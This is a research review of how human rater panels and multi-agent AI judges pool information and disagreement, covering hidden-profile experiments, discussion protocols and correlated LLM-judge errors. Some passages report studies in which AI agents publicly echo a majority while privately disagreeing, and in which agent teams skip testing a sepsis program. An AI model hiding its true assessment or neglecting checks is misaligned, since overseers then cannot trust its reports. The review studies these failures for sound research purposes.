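Putting raters in separate rooms doesn't guarantee independent judgments, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things. AI models have this problem too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones would.

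Separate labels also preserve disagreement. If three raters call an answer safe and two call it harmful, the developer can see the split. After a discussion, she may receive five identical labels and be unable to tell whether the two changed their minds or gave up. Raters who work alone also cost less, because they don't have to wait for each other.

Adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate when each rater is more often wrong than right. If each has only a 20 per cent chance of being correct, a majority of five is right 6 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 1 per cent. In a hidden profile, every rater's own information favours the wrong label, so hiring more raters with the same gaps only makes that label look more certain.

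### One chemist among five raters

In a hypothetical example, five raters review a chatbot's instructions for cleaning a workshop. Four find the advice helpful and label it safe. The fifth has studied chemistry and labels it dangerous because she knows that two of the recommended products give off a toxic gas when mixed. The majority label is still "safe". Averaging the raters' probability estimates doesn't help much either. If she puts the chance of danger at 90 per cent and the others each put it at 5 per cent, the average is 22 per cent.

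Giving more weight to reliable raters could make things worse. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes a common method, expectation maximisation, which estimates the correct answers and each rater's accuracy together. A rater who often departs from the majority gets a low accuracy estimate. If the chemist keeps flagging dangers that her colleagues can't see, her ratings may end up counting for less.

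The organiser could instead send an answer for a second look whenever any rater flags it. That would catch the cleaning advice, but also many harmless answers. If each of the five raters independently flags 5 per cent of safe outputs by mistake, about 23 per cent of safe outputs (1 − 0.95⁵) will get at least one flag.

The table compares this rule with stricter ones. It assumes that the chemist recognises every dangerous answer of this kind and that the other four flag one only by accident, 5 per cent of the time.

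| Flags needed for a second look | Dangerous answers caught (%) | Safe answers sent for a second look (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 23 |
| Two | 19 | 2 |
| Three (a majority) | 1 | 0.1 |

If even one other rater must agree with the chemist, the panel misses four-fifths of the dangerous answers. Letting a minority decide has also helped when AI models check other models' outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that letting four "invalid" votes override the rest beat a simple majority.

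The organiser can reduce the number of second looks by requiring a reason that somebody can check, such as the names of the two products. Suppose a rater who flags a safe answer can give such a reason one time in five, and the chemist can do so nine times in ten. The proportion of safe answers that get a second look falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, and the organiser still catches about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. In a batch of 1,000 answers of which ten are dangerous, she would miss about one dangerous answer and save about 175 second looks, or nearly six hours of work at two minutes each. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much harm the missed answer could cause.

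A reviewer's reason for flagging an output shows who should take the second look. Without a reason, flagged cleaning advice might go to another reviewer who knows no chemistry and would clear it. But a rule requiring reasons would have excluded the concerns of OpenAI's testers, who felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off but couldn't say what was wrong. An organiser could keep unexplained flags and check a sample of them.

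The chemist's case is easier than a true hidden profile, because she can see the danger on her own. Suppose instead that one rater knows the first product contains bleach, and another knows the second must never be mixed with bleach. Neither has any reason to flag the answer, so no threshold will catch it. The organiser would have to ask raters what they noticed as well as what they decided, even about answers they consider safe, and somebody would have to compare their notes.

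### Raters who exchange reasons

In the 2010s, researchers tested whether paid online workers label more accurately when they see each other's reasons. Drapeau and colleagues asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The guidelines contained some surprising rules, such as that a president counted as having lived in the country he served, but working in a place was not enough.

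On 20 of the hardest sentences, a majority vote was right 58 per cent of the time and expectation maximisation 64 per cent. Adding workers beyond the first three or four made no difference, because most of them made the same mistakes. In the new procedure, some workers explained their answers, and workers who disagreed with an earlier explanation could reconsider. This procedure was right 84 per cent of the time for the same cost.

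That figure depends on Drapeau and colleagues' decision to keep only workers who usually wrote more complex explanations than the median worker. In an early prototype, bad arguments led almost as many workers away from the right answer as good arguments led towards it. Also, the correct answer for all 20 sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have appeared to improve their accuracy.

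Some of the benefit may come from writing down a reason, even before anyone else reads it. In another of their tests, workers who only gave answers were right 59 per cent of the time, while those who also had to explain their answers were right 66 per cent of the time before they saw an opposing argument and 71 per cent afterwards. More than half of the gain came while workers were still working independently, though this may partly be because more careful workers were more likely to finish the longer task.

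Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of learning how others had voted. They put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed either sentences from the earlier study or product reviews that might be sarcastic. On the sentences, discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate, but seeing the others' labels without discussion or rereading the sentence did not.

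The groups without discussion had only 26 and 24 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Workers could also declare a case irresolvable, and the researchers excluded those answers when measuring accuracy, which may have raised the final scores. Still, groups that started with a two-to-one split ended with the majority's answer only about half the time.

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a live chat. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who talked, compared with 6.8 points among the 12 who read a single counterargument written in advance. Discussion took about 225 seconds of worker time per disputed answer on average, roughly 16 times the 14 or so seconds spent reading a counterargument.

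Chen and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent on a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers. Only 12 people took part, and the puzzles, unlike most safety-labelling tasks, were chosen to have one clearly best answer, so a persistent worker could usually prove her case.

These experiments show that a minority that is right can persuade the majority through discussion, which is what the chemist needs to do. They are weaker evidence about hidden profiles, because everyone in a group saw the same text and guidelines. Workers mainly pointed out a rule or detail that others had overlooked. All three studies also used the same small set of sentences about where people had lived.

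### What happens to disputed labels

Many projects now reserve discussion for cases in which raters disagree. In the first two stages of labelling for *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discussed each disagreement, and a senior researcher decided if they couldn't settle it. In the third stage, three workers labelled each item and the majority decided. The senior researcher saw only the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2 per cent) on which all three chose different labels. A worker outvoted two to one had no chance to explain why she disagreed.

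Adjudicators can also adopt other people's mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined labels that recorded whether a language model had made unsupported claims. Two authors separately judged cases where the original label and two models did not all agree. The models scored better against the new labels than against the original ones.

The original labels may well have been wrong, but the two adjudicators could read the models' reasons, while the labels came without any. A well-written explanation might have swayed them even when the label was right. They also never saw the cases where the label and both models agreed, although all three could have missed the same thing.

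An organiser can look for such mistakes by giving a specialist a random sample of unanimous labels. If a chemist checks 300 answers that everyone called safe and finds no danger, the true rate of missed chemical dangers is probably below 1 per cent. This would be a better safeguard than adjudication for the workshop cleaning advice if none of the original raters knew any chemistry.

Simulating the discussion with AI models is cheaper, but it hasn't reliably reproduced what people would decide. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), model debates that began from two experts' labels reached the experts' consensus only about half the time.

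### Missing facts and differing values

Discussion helps with some disagreements more than others. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide disagreements over safety labels into three kinds: someone misunderstood the task or did it badly, the policy is ambiguous, or people have different values. They point out that a majority vote treats all three alike.

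The chemist doesn't fit any of the three, because she knows something her colleagues don't. They all understand the task, the policy plainly forbids poisoning people, and everyone agrees with it. The whole panel could also lack the necessary information, so the table adds both cases.

| Why raters disagree | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| One rater knows a relevant fact | Only the chemist knows that the products react | Share the fact and rate again |
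| Nobody has a relevant fact | A medical question leaves out the patient's age | Add the information |
| A rater has misunderstood the task | She labels the user's question instead of the chatbot's answer | Better training and checks |
| The policy is unclear | It bans offensive language but doesn't mention quotations used in teaching | Rewrite the policy |
| Raters have different values | They disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be | Choose a standard openly, or keep the range of ratings |

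Missing information seems to cause disagreement among doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

For a subset of the cases, other physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the question involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed in 13.4 per cent of cases in which medicine had no clear answer, almost the same as the 13.2 per cent for questions with no uncertainty. Doctors apparently find it harder to agree on whether an answer is good when they have to guess what the patient meant than when the medical question is unsettled.

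These categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it is unexplained. Some may be chance, since a physician might grade the same answer differently on another day. In these cases, the missing facts were not in the conversation, so neither grader had them. Discussion could reveal that the two had made different assumptions, but not which was correct. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) similarly recommends adding context when a case is ambiguous and using deliberation when people's perspectives differ.

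Schaekermann and colleagues also asked workers why they had disagreed. When groups reached agreement, they were more likely to be right if members thought they had disagreed because context was missing, and less likely if members thought the case needed more expertise. A group without a chemist might therefore discuss the cleaning products and agree on the wrong answer. Groups were less likely to agree when members thought the case was subjective, the definition vague or the evidence contradictory.

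Experts can also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. A reliability of 1 would be perfect, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

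The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this scale because she wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses he rated 4, she rated 163 a 2. Averaging their ratings would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

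Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging can't resolve such differences, and their interviews support this. But the developer could solve part of the problem simply by deciding whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI. Both psychiatrists could then apply that rule, which would make their ratings consistent without settling whether the rule was a good one. The psychiatrists also didn't discuss their final ratings, so the study can't show whether either would have moved toward the other's rating.

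Showing raters each other's reasons and asking them to rate again can reveal whether they disagree because some lack a fact or because their values differ. If four people change their labels after reading the chemist's note, they lacked a fact. If they understand the note and still disagree, more facts of the same kind probably won't help.

### Rating alone, sharing reasons and rating again

Several procedures are meant to combine independent judgement with shared information. In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator summarises the answers, removes reasons that seem irrelevant and sends the summary back so that the experts can reconsider. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until all the experts agree. They remain anonymous and never interact directly.

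Anonymity makes it easier to change one's mind, and nobody can dominate the conversation. But when members hold different pieces of the relevant information (a hidden profile), the facilitator can easily mistake a reason that only one person gives for an irrelevant one and leave it out of the summary. Schaekermann and colleagues deliberately kept all the reasons in their procedure.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) allows more conversation. Experts study a question and make private estimates. They then see one another's anonymous estimates, discuss the reasons and evidence, and make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second set, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. Suppose the chemist explains the reaction, three of her colleagues raise their estimates of the danger from 5 to 85 per cent, and the fourth doesn't move. The average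 rises from 22 to 70 per cent, and the fourth colleague's doubt remains on record.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested whether clinicians benefit from sharing estimates without reasons. They recruited 2,941 clinicians through a mobile app. Each read a description of a patient, estimated the patient's risk from 0 to 100 and recommended a treatment. Some clinicians then saw the average estimate of four anonymous colleagues and answered again, twice. Others answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimate.

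| Measure | Saw colleagues' average | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of risk estimates, first round | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Accuracy of risk estimates, last round | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Rise in correct treatment choices, percentage points | 7.3 | 4.3 |

Accuracy here means closeness to the correct risk on a scale from 0 to 100, not the percentage of clinicians who got it right. Having time to think again produced about half of the improvement. Most of the rest came from the clinicians whose first estimates were least accurate. The most accurate quarter lost about three points whether or not they saw other people's estimates, so seeing the averages did little further harm to their accuracy.

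The averages helped because clinicians who were badly wrong changed their estimates more than those who were nearly right. In the example of the five raters, if everyone moves halfway towards the average of the other four, the chemist's rating falls from 90 to 47.5, her colleagues' ratings rise from 5 to about 16, and the group's average stays at 22. If she is sure of her facts and doesn't move, the average rises to 30.5. That is an improvement, but the group still thinks the answer is probably safe, because the others have seen only a number and still don't know which products react.

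Centola and colleagues also gave all the clinicians the same description, so their results don't show that averages can reveal facts held by one person. The clinicians benefited from seeing averages, whereas online workers gained nothing from seeing others' labels. One possible reason is that a clinician can see from an average risk estimate how far she is from her colleagues, but could see from a yes-or-no label only that they disagree. The clinicians' experiment was also far larger and could detect a smaller effect.

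An organiser can save time by holding a second round only for answers where somebody has given a checkable reason for concern. If the second round took each of the five raters four minutes per answer, a batch of 1,000 answers would require 333 hours of rater time, while the 58 or so flagged with a reason would require about 19.

Agreement after discussion is a poor measure of success. In a 2017 study, Pier and colleagues asked four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health to score the same grant applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another, so an application's score depended more on which panel reviewed it. Han and Kim (2026) similarly report in *Agreement Without Alignment* that clarifying the scoring instructions brought AI judges closer to each other but not to human experts.

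A developer could check whether discussion is mostly producing habits specific to each group by having two groups of raters separately discuss the same sample of answers. If each group agrees internally but the two groups give different labels, it mostly is, and the developer should compare the reasons each group wrote down. If only one group mentions a toxic gas, the labels probably differ because that group included a chemist and the other didn't.

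## Whether panels of AI models have the same weakness

Language models now do much of the work of raters and reviewers. For example, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade other models' business proposals for ethics and to search transcripts of their work for signs of negligence. If several models judge together, each with part of the evidence, they could fail as the students at Miami University did.

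Large experiments are also easier to run with models than with people. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, running each task ten times per model. That makes 9,750 discussions, about three times the number of groups in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis of studies with people. However, ten runs of one model vary less than ten groups of people, so the additional discussions provide less information than their number suggests.

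### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues first posted their set of tasks, HiddenBench, in May 2025. Each group has three or four agents, copies of a language model that play the members. All of them receive the shared facts, and each also receives information that the others don't have. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

In one task, the leaders of a village must choose where to evacuate. West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels. East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out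 the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which can still be reached by its driveway. As in Siebe's example of the busy dean, a fact can look harmless until somebody combines it with another.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 wrote another 200 candidate tasks. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 agents on each candidate ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among them, and recorded their choices before any discussion. They kept a task only if agents were right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with divided facts. Of the 200 candidates, 57 passed.

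The instructions for writing the tasks required that the answer be uncertain if any unshared fact was missing. Real reviews may not be as demanding in this respect.

After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single models with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67 per cent after discussion and 98 per cent with all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well working alone did not reliably do well in a group. Versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

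Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. But the larger groups had different tasks, only five for each size, and every extra agent held another fact that the group needed. If each agent has an 80 per cent chance of stating its fact, all the facts are mentioned in 41 per cent of discussions among four agents but only 21 per cent among seven. The result is a reason to avoid splitting a file among more reviewers, but it doesn't show that adding a second reviewer for the same pages would do harm.

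### People and models on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people recruited online. Each group chatted by text for 15 minutes. Members earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was right. The table gives the percentage of members who chose correctly.

| Group members | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, before discussion |
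|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54 per cent of the gap for people and 31 per cent for GPT-4.1. This is some evidence that people pooled their facts better, although GPT-4.1 was better at using a complete set. The evidence applies only to GPT-4.1, not to AI models in general. In another of the tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 89 per cent after discussion on three HiddenBench tasks, well above the people's score.

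The experimenters also tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, by putting everything each agent knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4 to 93 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 per cent. Most of the failure therefore came from agents not sharing facts. Many people, by contrast, keep their first choice even after reading all the facts.

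The tasks may partly explain the difference. In HiddenBench the complete facts are supposed to rule out every option but one, whereas a person comparing job applicants can always decide that an unwelcome fact matters less. People also did well when Lightle and colleagues assigned a monetary value to every rating and let them keep their sheets. The agents may also have had less of a first choice to defend, since the prompt for the final vote includes the discussion but not the agent's earlier vote.

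### Remedies for groups of agents

Li and colleagues tried several remedies, most of them similar to those psychologists have tried on people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices without and with each remedy.

| Remedy | Number of tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling agents that others may have different facts | 3 | 23 → 37 | |
| Asking agents to share everything | 3 | 23 → 47 | |
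| Telling one agent in four to dissent | 3 | 23 → 49 | 89 → 31 |
| Adding a secretary that summarises each round | 18 | 4 → 24 | 17 → 71 |
| A two-stage procedure | 18 | 4 → 80 | 17 → 73 |
| Putting all of an agent's facts in its first message | 18 | 4 → 93 | 17 → 98 |

The rows for three tasks and for 18 tasks can't be compared directly, so each remedy is best judged against its own baseline. Without help, GPT-4.1 scored 23 per cent on the three handwritten tasks but 4 per cent on a set of 18 that included them. If the conditions were the same, it must have failed almost every time on the other 15. But it averaged about 34 per cent over all 65 tasks, so something besides the choice of tasks probably differed too.

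Asking agents to share everything they knew worked much less well than disclosing it all automatically. One reason may be that the standard instructions told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. Another may be that agents had to recognise which facts were worth mentioning, and a truck heading for a tunnel is not an obvious reason to avoid East Town.

The two-stage procedure avoids part of this problem without telling agents that their facts differ. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This is encouraging for an organiser who can't force full disclosure, but the procedure suits HiddenBench unusually well, because an agent with a single unshared fact can easily share it in two rounds. A reviewer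 who has spent a week testing a chatbot may have 50 unshared facts, too many to share at one or two per round.

The dissenting agent was instructed to object, so this was a test of assigned dissent. Adding the dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's by almost two-thirds. Adding more dissenters to the GPT-4.1 groups removed much of the benefit. Authentic dissent helped groups of people in Munich, but a group of agents that already pools its facts has little to gain from an objector and can do worse with one. A company would have to test the model it planned to use, on more than three tasks.

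Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups scored 11 per cent after five rounds, 23 per cent after 15 and 13 per cent after 20. These differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

### Models from 2026

The 15 models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, but some of their successors have the same weakness. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The majority chose the right answer in 25 per cent of group discussions, while the model was right 90 per cent of the time when given all the facts. Agents stated their unshared facts in full in only about 2 per cent of cases, though this figure comes from a search for matching text, which would have missed paraphrases.

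Imel and colleagues then asked a separate copy of the model to decide from a record of the discussion. It was right 26 per cent of the time with the full transcript and 36 per cent with no notes. A board that reads the minutes of an AI panel's meeting could likewise end up worse informed than one that reads nothing, because the minutes mostly repeat the misleading shared facts.

The study also found something like the common-knowledge effect. In a new set of tasks, a model received every fact, each with a tag listing the agents who had stated it. Where the shared facts were misleading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73 per cent of the time with the tags and 97 per cent without them, with the facts in the same order. So disclosing every fact is not always enough for models either, which is another reason for merged notes to leave out how many people reported each point. When the shared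 facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 11 points. Several reports of a fault are stronger evidence than one if the reporters found it independently, but here the experimenters had given every agent the same fact.

Agents can also hide their disagreement. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five agents chose between two job candidates. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. Each agent also gave its answer privately in response to a separate question. An agent that privately disagreed with the majority but published the majority's answer counted as withholding dissent.

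Suppose agents withhold dissent on a proportion *c* of the occasions when they could voice it, and an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. Let *γ* be the net rate at which openly voiced disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. If only a few agents are right at first, their number changes each round by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

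The correct minority grows if this is greater than one, which requires *c* to be below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the group can recover if agents withhold dissent less than about 55 per cent of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40 per cent.

The experiments broadly fitted the model. The further a group was above its limit, the less discussion helped, both on the hiring task and on HiddenBench. Telling agents to answer honestly, even if everyone else disagreed, reduced withholding, and telling them that the team valued agreement increased it.

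Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but they were also quicker to adopt the majority's answer in private. Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that these private answers show what a model really believes. The reasoning models mainly shared findings that supported their own choice, much as people do, though each agent could post only one finding a round and so had to select. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question and gained more from discussion, so a more capable reviewer won't necessarily share more of what it knows.

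### Choosing who speaks next

The best results on HiddenBench come from controlling the discussion. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks every agent after each message how likely it thinks each option is. The system uses the answers and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then asks an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute after a long silence. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the one that has spoken least.

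Across 12 models, groups that took turns in a fixed order chose correctly on 26 per cent of tasks. When the system used simple rules to choose requests, the groups were correct on 83 per cent. Models that received all the facts and didn't discuss them averaged 70 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, went from 43 per cent with fixed turns to 100 per cent with the simple rules. On average, the rules did slightly better than a trained controller or a language model making the same choices.

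Babu and colleagues also removed one kind of request at a time. Removing requests to under-used agents hurt results the most, followed by removing requests for new facts. Removing requests to explain disagreements made little difference. This agrees with the evidence that agents fail mainly by not disclosing what they know. When GPT-4o facilitated discussions among people, it also got quiet members to contribute, but the groups' decisions did not improve.

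Before the system makes a request, a statistical check compares the likely effects of the alternatives. The check's guarantee covers only the choice of request, not the final answer. A version without the check did about as well, at 84 per cent across 15 models. The useful part for a review panel is probably the simple step of tracking who has said little and asking them for a fact that nobody has mentioned.

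Dividing evidence does less damage in tasks that weren't designed as hidden profiles. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split reliable medical information among agents. This lowered the accuracy of answers by 7 per cent in one set of cases and 12 per cent in another, compared with keeping all the information in one place. But the agents' joint account of the patient became about 34 per cent less accurate. A panel could therefore approve the right release and still give the next panel a file that lacks important facts.

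### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also fail because nobody looks for the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The two goals were incompatible because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 a patient even if everyone else was discharged.

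In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was lower than the single agent's by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the Mythos Preview team did only 3 points worse than the single agent. So neither a model's behaviour alone nor its behaviour in a team on one task reliably predicted how its teams would behave on another.

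Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. That figure is less certain than it sounds, because the model that classified the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, and the same behaviours explained the news results less well.

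Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either. The most effective approach was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The lead made sure the whole program was tested, and the written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

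Any programmer could have run the test, so this was not a hidden profile, but review panels can fail in the same way. If four AI reviewers each receive one chapter of a safety report, all four may review their chapters well without checking whether the chapters fit together. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so a company using other models would need to repeat the study.

### Panels of model judges

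Models that score answers usually work separately, and their votes are less independent than their number suggests. If *k* judges make mistakes with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

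*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, so using models from different companies may not solve the problem. A panel also does not necessarily beat its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle score of three language models was never more accurate overall than the best single judge, although the researchers identified that judge only after seeing the results. The three models also repeated 56 per cent of another judge's mistakes about health answers, about twice as many as independent judges would have.

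*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a way to catch such shared mistakes by estimating which verdicts are risky even when at least 80 per cent of the judges agree. This method separated right from wrong verdicts better than the methods it was compared with.

How well agreement among models can substitute for human judgement depends on what they are judging. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. When rating how well an answer did its task, models agreed with people 88 per cent as closely as people agreed with one another. On two more subjective scales, the figures were 58 and 66 per cent.

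Shared errors differ from hidden profiles because the judges all have the same gaps. But when judges have different evidence, combining their scores can discard it completely. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that the delivery matches the order, and no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers. On 60 such problems, with a few more product details to compare, the best way of combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the details themselves gave 60.

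Scores were enough in another of Chu and Shen's tasks, in which three agents each read a separate, imperfect sensor on the same machine. Each reading was evidence by itself, so the right formula could combine the agents' probabilities without losing information. Scores may also be enough for a developer whose judges are separately measuring the same thing, but she needs the facts each judge has if one sees the chatbot's answer and another sees the customer's file.

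Unlike the chair of a human board, she can also copy all the evidence to every reviewer at the start. This may fail if the file is very long or some of it is confidential. Reviewers may also misread a complete file. When Chu and Shen gave a model a compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked about one of them, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 once they let it reason for longer.
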